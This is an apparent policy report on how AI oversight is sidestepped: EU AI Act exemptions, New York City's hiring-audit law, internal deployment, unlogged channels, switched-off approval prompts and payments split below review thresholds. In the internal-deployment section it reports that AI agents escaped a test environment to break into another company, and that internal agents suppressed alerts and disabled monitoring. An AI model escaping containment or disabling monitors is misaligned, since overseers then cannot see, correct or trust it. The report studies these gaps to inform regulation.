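- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. It might flag branches whose refusal rates have jumped.
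- It prepares for an assessment, for example by collecting an applicant's documents.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation. The lender therefore can't use Article 6(3) to exempt its scoring agent, even if officers sign every refusal.

This gives the lender a reason to document the work as separate systems. It could register one small system that produces scores and describe the agents around it as clerical tools, including one that decides which documents the scoring system receives. The Commission's draft guidelines seem to address this. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the guidelines treat the four conditions as a closed list to be read narrowly and include language against circumvention aimed at modular and agentic systems.

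The provider decides whether Article 6(3) applies. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale or into service, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. A company that builds an AI system for its own use under its own name counts as the provider, so the lender could write the description, apply the test to it and then use the system.

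The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit a provider's ability to avoid the high-risk classification through wording alone. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is "insufficient" if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. This would largely prevent a provider from avoiding the classification by selling a school tool as a general-purpose model. The draft also restates that deployers take on a provider's duties if they change a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, as the lender would by using a general office assistant to assess borrowers.

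The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act required the Commission to provide them by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version. A provider that classified its system in good faith this spring had to do so without the guidelines.

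### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring registration of systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). Lawmakers kept the requirement, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but cut two items from the registration form.

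A provider must still enter in the database its own name, the system's name, purpose and status, and which of the four conditions it relies on. It no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where the system is available. A consumer group could therefore learn that the lender considers an agent "preparatory", but not why. An authority can still demand the full assessment, but it has less information in the database to help it choose which assessments to demand.

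The database also contains only the exemptions that providers report. A provider that decides its system isn't on the Annex III list, or isn't an AI system, has no exemption to register.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for systems on the Annex III list, which includes credit scoring, were delayed by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products were delayed by a year. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. They also postponed Article 6, so the duty to write down why a listed system is not high-risk now starts in December 2027.

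The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place. That is a fair reason, since companies can't easily meet unfinished standards. But the delay also gives companies more time to qualify for the exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market or in service before the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. If the lender put a scoring system into service in November 2027 and left its design alone, it could keep using it without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

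How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. AI products change often, so the protection may not last long. But it gives companies a reason to launch early and then describe each later improvement as minor.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City offers the best evidence of what happens when companies judge whether a rule covers them. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it each year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

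A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 45% and an interview 55%. It relies on the score more heavily but doesn't need an audit, as long as it never uses the score to overrule conclusions from other factors. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the Court asked how strongly the lender drew on the score, not whether the score outranked every other factor.

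*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked employers to correct mistakes.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
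| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants. Other counts from the period are also low. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found public results from five companies in the law's first months, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported around 25 by September 2024.

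### Why a missing audit proved nothing

The study does not show that the roughly 95% of employers with no visible audit were breaking the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It might also have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which applies.

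The researchers named this state null compliance, meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer is fully compliant or in plain breach. The overall compliance rate is also uncertain, because the public does not know how many employers use tools the law covers. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The share meeting the publishing requirement could therefore range from about 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did. Even that range assumes that none of the 14 published out of caution when the law did not apply to them, and one employer did post an audit beneath a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

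Employers' replies suggest that the scope decision is an important cause. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Columbia News Service reported that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether. Employers that stopped using the tools have no audit to publish and have done nothing wrong, but whether their applicants are better off depends on how fair the human screeners are.

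The published audits looked reassuring. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning line, known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, yet *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8. Auditors had left out around a fifth of the results because the groups concerned made up less than 2% of the data. Many of the omitted groups were indigenous people.

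The researchers thought it unlikely that nearly all the tools were fair. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer in the city had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. This is what we would expect to see if employers withheld bad results, though it doesn't prove that they did. The average published ratio is therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general, for the same reason that the lender's gated actions were a poor guide to all its actions.

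The EU's database should remove part of this uncertainty, because a provider that uses Article 6(3) has to declare it there, and others can then check the claim. New York has no such requirement for the 23 employers that considered themselves outside its law, and no central register even for the audits that employers do publish.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same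 set.

The gap is large, even though both sides could read the same documents. The Comptroller blamed the department's procedure, saying it had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The auditors identified potential problems, and no court has ruled on them. The findings cover only 32 companies, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for employers in general.

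The department otherwise relied on complaints, and most of those may never have arrived. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. Even a working hotline would have been of limited use, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored their applications and cannot know how much weight the employer gave the score. The city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024, but that is very weak evidence about whether employers were complying.

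The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could matter most, because they would let an official compare what a tool does with what the employer says it does. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

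### The employers' side

Employers have reasonable complaints about these rules. Whether Local Law 144 covers a tool is, in DLA Piper's words, "a highly fact-specific analysis", and the answer can change when a hiring manager starts giving a score more weight. An employer usually leases the software, so both it and its auditor may lack access to the underlying model and training data. An employer that recruits in several places also has to satisfy several laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, discusses New York's law alongside an Illinois law that has imposed its own notice requirements for AI in employment since January 2026. The European rules are no easier to apply, as the expert study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues showed.

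Publishing an audit also creates a legal risk. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 doesn't violate it. But the figure could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, or prompt a federal investigation. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered a safe harbour, meaning protection for employers whose audits reveal a problem. The city's fines for one continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer might therefore be right to advise a client not to publish, especially while the city was finding one problem in 32 companies.

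An honest employer can therefore be worse off being candid than reading the definition so that the rule does not apply. A safe harbour would reduce that disadvantage, but one that was too generous would let employers publish evidence of discrimination and continue as before. After the Comptroller's audit, DLA Piper advised employers to consider having outside lawyers check their existing bias audits under legal privilege. Such checks may well lead employers to fix faults in their tools, but privilege would also let them keep the lawyers' findings from applicants and the public.

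## Moving AI work to internal, private or unlogged channels

Even an accurate description of an AI system is of little use to reviewers if the work happens where they cannot see it. At the lender, a wrongful default notice does the same damage whether the letter agent writes it or a loan officer drafts it with a chatbot on a personal phone, but only the letter agent leaves an entry in the lender's records.

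| Where the work runs | Record that disappears | Who could still see the action |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company that developed the AI | Release documents, customers' complaints, outside tests | The developer's staff and monitors, and anyone outside whom the action affects |
| On a downloaded model on the deployer's own servers | The model provider's traffic records and misuse checks | The deployer, if it keeps logs, and any outside service the agent calls |
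| Under a contract that limits data retention | The provider's stored copy of requests and answers | The provider while the request runs, and the deployer, if it keeps logs |
| Through an employee's personal account | The employer's logs and approval queue | The employee, the AI company and whoever receives the result |
| With approval prompts switched off | A person's decision on each action | Anyone who later reads the agent's transcript |

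### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because they use their newest systems for real work before anyone else has access. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected internal deployment to increase. An AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers are its researchers, so a company that automates their work can extend its lead over competitors. It might even release less to the public to protect that lead.

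*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how an internal system can differ from the product built on the same model. Customers usually get a version that refuses harmful requests, through an interface that limits and logs what they do. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that tries to comply with any request, and may let it edit the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper argue that once a system can change software that other systems depend on, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

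A public release also produces evidence that the developer does not control, such as users' complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. Internal use produces none of this unless its effects reach someone outside. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that an unreleased model was partly responsible. Hugging Face could see that someone had entered its servers, but outsiders would have had nothing to notice if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own research.

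In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

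Without outside evidence, oversight depends mostly on the developer's own monitoring. OpenAI has published a figure for how much of its internal agents' activity it monitors, but that figure is reliable only if the monitor stays on. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Developers have good reasons to use models internally first. Researchers need versions without safeguards to find out what a model can do and whether the safeguards work. Employees are easier to hold accountable than anonymous customers, and an unfinished model may not be fit for release. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies apply less scrutiny to internal systems, but acknowledged there was no public evidence either way.

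### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared four legal frameworks as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps. The rules are unclear about whether they cover internal use, they assess systems at fixed moments although internal systems keep changing, and they leave authorities dependent on what developers disclose. The table summarises their comparison and updates each framework's legal position.

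| Framework | Does it reach internal use? | When must the developer reassess? | What does the authority receive? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Probably, once a system goes into service for the developer's "own use" | When capabilities change materially, as judged by the developer | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents, with detailed model reports only for models on the market | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
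| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined | Framework review every year, risk summaries every quarter | Confidential summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in nearly identical words | As in California | Confidential summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
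| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | It arguably creates a duty to take part, but its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only outside release | Before deployment, with yearly updates to Congress | Code, data and model weights, if the authority asks | Senate bill, introduced in September 2025 |

The European rules have the broadest wording. The AI Act covers systems put into service for a company's own use, and Kwon and Casper think the research exemption should not cover AI that speeds up commercial model development. Coverage of models is less clear, because the relevant article applies only to models placed on the market. However, under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that goes into service. Most internal models would then be covered, because a company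 has to connect a model to tools and data before it can do much work.

If that reading is right, it might also trigger the detailed model reports, which are required when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper still expect European authorities to receive mainly the high-level framework for purely internal systems. No court has settled the point, and recitals are not binding on their own, so a developer has some room to choose the reading that requires less paperwork.

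Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the EU and US, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. California and New York have since defined the word as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report when it releases a model, but not when its own staff start using one. Both states deal with internal use through separate duties.

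New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". The Act does not define that phrase, so the developer can largely decide when a trial has become extensive use. The state can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep the frameworks vague.

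Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The state does not receive the underlying test results, and the Act exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The summaries would not cover an internal agent that routinely made smaller mistakes.

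Incident reports have a similar limit. Under the Act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer's monitors counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an agent switched off a monitor for an afternoon and harmed nobody, the developer could argue that neither definition applies.

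Reports on fixed dates can miss changes to an internal system, because it has no release to mark a new version. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may have very different abilities, but if the company judges each change minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary.

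The federal bill suffers most from its dependence on disclosure. Officials could demand a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only once they knew the bill covered that developer. To determine this, they would need information such as how much computing power the developer used, which they couldn't demand until they knew it was covered. A developer could therefore go years without meeting the bill's duty to take part, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

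New York's register solves part of this problem. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the portal opened in November and that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate says the Act takes effect on the same date. But a registration lists only the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, not the models it uses internally.

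California has no register, but it protects employees who report certain risks, while New York's Act does not. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Chip Dispatch reports that the law takes effect in 2027.

Part of the problem is hard to solve through drafting, because an AI system that writes code for its successor is doing useful work and taking part in research at the same time. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. They also consider a limit on the total computing power used to run it. A test based on what the system does fits the risk better, but authorities would have to rely on the company's own account. Computing power is easier to check, although a company can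 use a lot of it on harmless work. Either seems better than leaving "extensively" undefined.

Trade secrets are a fair objection to fuller disclosure, but other industries have found ways to handle them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before testing. Some proposals would similarly place outside evaluators inside AI laboratories.

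### The federal framework for access to new models

The 2026 US framework for government access to new models centers on release and does not clearly cover internal use. It began with a June 2 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could ask whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

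The order does not mention internal use, and it states that nothing in the section creates mandatory licensing. The review period counts back from a planned release date, and a model that a developer keeps for its own staff has no such date.

The administration had still not published the framework in October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). People briefed on it told Axios that officials had encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible (*Scoop*, 2026). This makes some sense, since officials may learn little about the final product by testing an early version. But with this timing, a developer could have used a model internally for months before officials saw it.

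Under the terms Axios reports, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, a developer that volunteered a model would have to cut back its internal use of that model for up to 30 days, but could resume normal use afterwards.

### Downloaded models and limited retention

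The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. If the lender ran its letter agent this way, the model's developer could not spot misuse or give records to an investigator. A company that rented servers to the lender would know how much computing the lender used, but would not normally read the letters. The payment network and the borrower would still see whatever reached them.

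Axios reports that the federal framework currently excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Nolan points out that the exclusion seems to cover the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A deployer that downloads one of these models may therefore avoid both a provider's monitoring and any federal review before release.

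A contract that limits retention removes less oversight. AI companies commonly store business customers' requests and answers for a short period, often 30 days, to investigate misuse. Under a zero-retention contract, the company discards them after answering. It can still run an automated check while handling a request and block the request if the check finds a problem. But if a pattern of harmful letters came to light a month later, the company could not go back and read them.

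Both arrangements can be proper, since they protect confidential information. Running a model locally can also be cheaper or faster. Researchers may prefer a local model because a provider can change a hosted one halfway through an experiment.

These are mostly reasons to keep copies away from outsiders, and they give the lender little reason to stop keeping its own. An auditor can still review the work if the lender moves its agent in-house and logs everything, but if the lender stops logging at the same time, confidentiality is a much less convincing explanation. Privacy law limits how long a company may keep personal data, but that normally calls for a deletion schedule and seems unlikely to call for never keeping records at all.

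The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, once the postponed duties apply. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. A lender that leaves all logging to its provider and then signs a zero-retention contract might argue that it has no logs to keep.

### Approval prompts that users switch off

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users can often switch these prompts off. The agent's transcript usually survives, so a colleague can find out later what the agent did, but nobody reviews its actions beforehand.

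The best usage figures come from Anthropic's study of its own customers. New users of its coding agent approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

These figures count sessions regardless of the stakes, so an experiment on a disposable copy of some software would count the same as a change to a live payments system. They also come from one company's coding product and may not apply to agents that send letters or move money.

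Leaving the prompts on does not guarantee a real review either. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. Most of the requests may well have been harmless, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that people look closely. Users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and what might follow from it, and overloaded people are more likely to accept a machine's suggestion. Researchers call the resulting habit of approving without reading "approval fatigue".

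Experience may not solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite a long-standing finding that operators lose the skill to step in as automation leaves them less to do. Their position paper relies on other people's research, so it explains why an approval might mean little but doesn't measure how often that happens.

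Even if the lender keeps prompts only for risky steps, such as payments and default notices, any employee may still be able to turn them off. A month with few approvals could then mean either that the agents did little risky work or that staff had turned off the prompts. The lender could avoid this ambiguity by controlling the setting centrally and logging every change to it.

As a compromise, some products now replace human approval with a second AI model that judges each action and stops those that look dangerous. The lender would still have a record, but of a program's decision rather than a person's.

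### Personal accounts at work

An employee who uses a personal AI account for work moves the work outside the employer's systems. Suppose a loan officer at the lender pastes a borrower's file into a chatbot at home and asks for a default notice. The lender has no log of the request, and its monitor never receives the draft. If the officer copies the text into an ordinary email, the letter appears in the lender's records as written by a person. The AI company may have the full conversation, but it cannot know that the lender's policy required approval.

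A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI.

The survey is good evidence that the practice is common, but it counted people, so it doesn't measure how much AI work escapes oversight. Someone who once used AI to tidy up an email counts the same as someone who uses it to draft legal notices every day. Hiding AI use can also mean presenting AI output as one's own work, even when the tool is approved. Respondents may have understated their rule-breaking.

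Most of the motives are probably mundane. The approved tool may be slow or poor, or the employer may not have provided one. In that case, a ban mostly moves the work onto personal phones. A decent approved tool would do more than a ban to bring the work back into the lender's logs.

### The bankers' text messages

US financial regulators have already dealt with a large-scale version of this problem. Brokers must keep copies of their business communications so that supervisors and regulators can read them later. Over several years, staff at many of the largest firms moved some of those conversations to personal text messages, WhatsApp and private email, which their firms did not preserve.

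The first big case was against J.P. Morgan's brokerage business in December 2021. The firm admitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that its employees had often discussed business on personal devices between January 2018 and November 2020. The practice was firm-wide and not hidden internally. Managing directors and other senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules did it too. During the same period, the firm often did not search employees' personal devices when answering subpoenas and document requests in numerous SEC investigations. It paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives.

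The SEC then looked at other firms. Their official archives would not have contained the missing messages, so the firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of senior and junior bankers and traders. In September 2022, the SEC announced more than $1.1 billion in penalties against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced a further $710 million on the same day. By early 2025, the two agencies' penalties totaled more than $3 billion across over 100 firms.

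Brokers had a duty to keep the records, so failing to keep them was itself a violation, and the SEC did not have to prove that the messages concealed fraud or harmed a client. The penalties are therefore a poor measure of harm, and many of the lost messages were probably harmless. New York City's hiring law differs mainly in that a missing audit might mean only that the employer had no tool to audit.

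That was one reason people criticised the campaign. In January 2025, the SEC announced settlements with another twelve firms for more than $63 million. A week later, Mark Uyeda became its acting chairman. He and fellow commissioner Hester Peirce had urged the SEC a few months earlier to rethink its approach to these cases. In April 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulatory body, asked its members how it should modernise its rules, including those on keeping digital communications.

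Investigators may find it harder to discover unlogged AI use than regulators would find it to apply similar penalties. Text messages usually stay on somebody's phone, so investigators could recover a sample years later. An AI request under a zero-retention contract may leave no copy anywhere unless the deployer kept one. Without a copy, an investigator at the lender would have to start from the letters borrowers received or the payments that left its accounts, and work out how each one came about.

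## Staying below thresholds and acting between inspections

The bankers broke a rule by taking their messages off the record, but when review depends on an action's size or happens on known dates, an organisation can avoid it while keeping complete records and using approved channels. At the lender, where payments above $10,000 need approval, an employee who wants to send a $24,000 refund today can have the money agent send three payments of $8,000. A supplier's bill of $10,400 can be split, with $9,900 billed now and $500 added to next month's bill. If the auditor always visits in the last week of the quarter, the lender can hold doubtful default notices until the week after.

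A size limit gives deployers a reason to keep actions just below it, because slightly larger actions are treated very differently. For example, a payment of $10,000 might go out immediately, while one of $10,001 waits two days for approval. A limit can also fail without any manipulation if many harmful actions are small.

### Finding avoidance in the numbers

Economists call an excess of cases just under a limit "bunching". Without manipulation, the number of payments should change fairly smoothly with their size. An analyst can therefore estimate the normal pattern from payments well away from the limit and compare it with those nearby. Suppose the lender's ledger for one quarter looks like this:

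| Payment | Expected number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| $8,001 to $9,000 | 340 | 345 |
| $9,001 to $10,000 | 310 | 450 |
| $10,001 to $11,000 | 280 | 150 |
| $11,001 to $12,000 | 255 | 250 |

There are 140 more payments than expected just below the limit and 130 fewer just above it, so staff probably reduced about 130 payments to stay within the limit. But people also like round numbers, so some would have chosen $10,000 anyway. The lender could check by announcing a new limit of $8,700. Payments that staff had reduced to avoid review should then move below the new limit, while those rounded out of habit should stay at $10,000.

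This test would miss the $24,000 refund, because none of its three parts is near the limit. To find it, the lender would have to add up payments to the same recipient over several days or weeks.

Analysts can also use a change in the limit to detect actions that people would not have attempted under review. They compare newly exempt activity with similar activity that still needs review. If only the newly exempt activity increases, review was probably discouraging some of it. US merger control is the best-known example.

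### The 2001 change in US merger control

US law prohibits mergers of any size that may substantially lessen competition. But until the late 1970s, companies generally did not have to tell the government about a merger in advance. Some rivals merged quietly, hoping that officials would find out too late to separate them. The government spent 17 years challenging El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of its only potential rival in one market, and the case went to the Supreme Court seven times.

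The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires merging companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for up to 30 days. Congress exempted small deals because it thought only large ones could do serious harm. Officials can still challenge an exempt deal if they find out about it.

The main size threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million on February 1, 2001 (FTC, 2001). The FTC and Department of Justice (2002) counted 2,376 notifications in fiscal 2001, about half as many as the year before, even though the old threshold applied for the first four months.

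In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used this change to study what notification had been preventing. He divided mergers by size into those that had just become exempt and those that still required notification. He also separated "horizontal" mergers, between companies in the same industry, from all others. Horizontal mergers are more likely to reduce competition, so the companies involved have more reason to fear review.

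The main estimate takes the difference in growth between horizontal and other mergers among newly exempt deals, then subtracts the same difference among deals that still required notification. This removes the effect of a recession or a stock market boom if it changed the balance between horizontal and other mergers equally in both size groups.

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The study's online appendix (2018) puts the increase at 324 such mergers a year. It reports similar results when excluding software companies, which accounted for many of the exempt deals, and when excluding deals above $150 million, which might have made a poor comparison. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the extra mergers affected more than $50 billion of US output over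 ten years.

The authorities blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine a year afterwards, but the 324 extra mergers suggest that the main effect of notification was to discourage companies from trying. Judging notification by the number of blocked mergers would miss that effect. The lender could make the same mistake if it abolished an approval step because reviewers rarely refused anything.

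### What the critics said

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that raising the threshold had increased mergers but argued that the study had not shown any harm. The study treated companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code. These codes are usually much broader than the markets in which companies compete. Two funeral homes in different states, for example, have the same code even though they have no customers in common. Stapp cited research on 80 cartel indictments, and in 52 of them the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market.

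The extra mergers could also have been useful ones that companies had avoided because of the cost of notification or the risk of a mistaken challenge. Blocked mergers were too rare for the study to show whether their number had really changed. Wollmann acknowledged that the findings alone could not show which threshold was better.

The cost of paperwork is probably not the main explanation, because mergers between companies that didn't compete avoided the same paperwork and did not increase in the same way. The fear of a mistaken challenge is harder to rule out, since it mostly affects competitors. Wollmann needed data on local markets and on what happened to customers to find out whether the mergers did harm.

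### Dialysis clinics

Dialysis clinics filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients typically need three sessions a week, so they choose a clinic near home, and two clinics in a small town may be each other's only competition. A clinic might be worth only $3 million to $5 million, so for most of the period Wollmann studied, a chain could buy a rival with a dozen clinics without notifying anyone. Medicare, a public insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. Less competition should therefore lead to more illness and death rather than higher prices.

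Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* tracks about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them reportable. The FTC prevented around 300 by requiring the companies to sell certain clinics to another buyer before the rest of the deal could proceed.

The study measured the expected loss of competition by the increase in a standard index of market concentration:

predicted increase = 2 × buyer's market share × target's market share

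A merger raises measured market concentration by twice the product of the two firms' market shares, in percent. If two of ten equally sized firms merge, the increase is 2 × 10 × 10, or 200 points. If two of three merge, it is about 2,200. Under the official 2010 guidelines, a rise of more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market was presumed likely to increase market power.

| | Reportable purchases | Exempt purchases |
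|---|---|---|
| Share of all ownership changes | About half | About half |
| FTC forced a sale when the purchase would greatly increase concentration | Nearly 90% of the time | Almost never |
| Patients' health after purchases that would greatly increase concentration | No relationship with predicted concentration | Survival rate down 2 points from 86%, hospitalisation rate up 4 points from 64% |

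Wollmann's 2020 working paper on the same industry found that exempt and reportable purchases had very similar predicted effects on concentration, so the FTC's almost never acting on exempt purchases was not because they looked harmless. The FTC also did not seem to target large deals just for their size, because among reportable purchases it was no more likely to act on those in bigger mergers. Patients' health was stable before the exempt purchases, so the later decline does not look like the continuation of an earlier trend.

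Reportable purchases did no visible harm because the FTC had removed the most dangerous ones before they took effect. This explains why an earlier study by Cutler, Dafny and Ody found that greater predicted concentration from mergers between national dialysis chains did not lead to worse care. All those mergers were large enough to be reportable. It took data on exempt purchases to show that FTC review had prevented the harm. Without that data, someone might conclude that local monopolies in dialysis are safe and that the FTC could stop reviewing them.

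Wollmann then used a model to estimate what would have happened if every purchase had been reportable. The benefits, mostly from longer lives, came to about $2.1 billion, compared with $10 million in extra costs for the government. The estimate relies on assumptions about how companies would respond, and it leaves out their notification costs. Those costs would have to average about $1 million per exempt clinic purchase to cancel the benefits, which seems very unlikely for clinics worth a few million dollars.

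The dialysis study answers most of Stapp's criticism for that industry. It defined markets roughly by county, or by a 20-mile radius in a further check, measured harm to patients directly, and had hundreds of enforcement actions to compare. But it does not show that the 324 extra mergers a year in other industries were harmful. Dialysis markets are unusually local and concentrated, and Wollmann's expectation that expanding notification would be beneficial in many other industries is still an inference.

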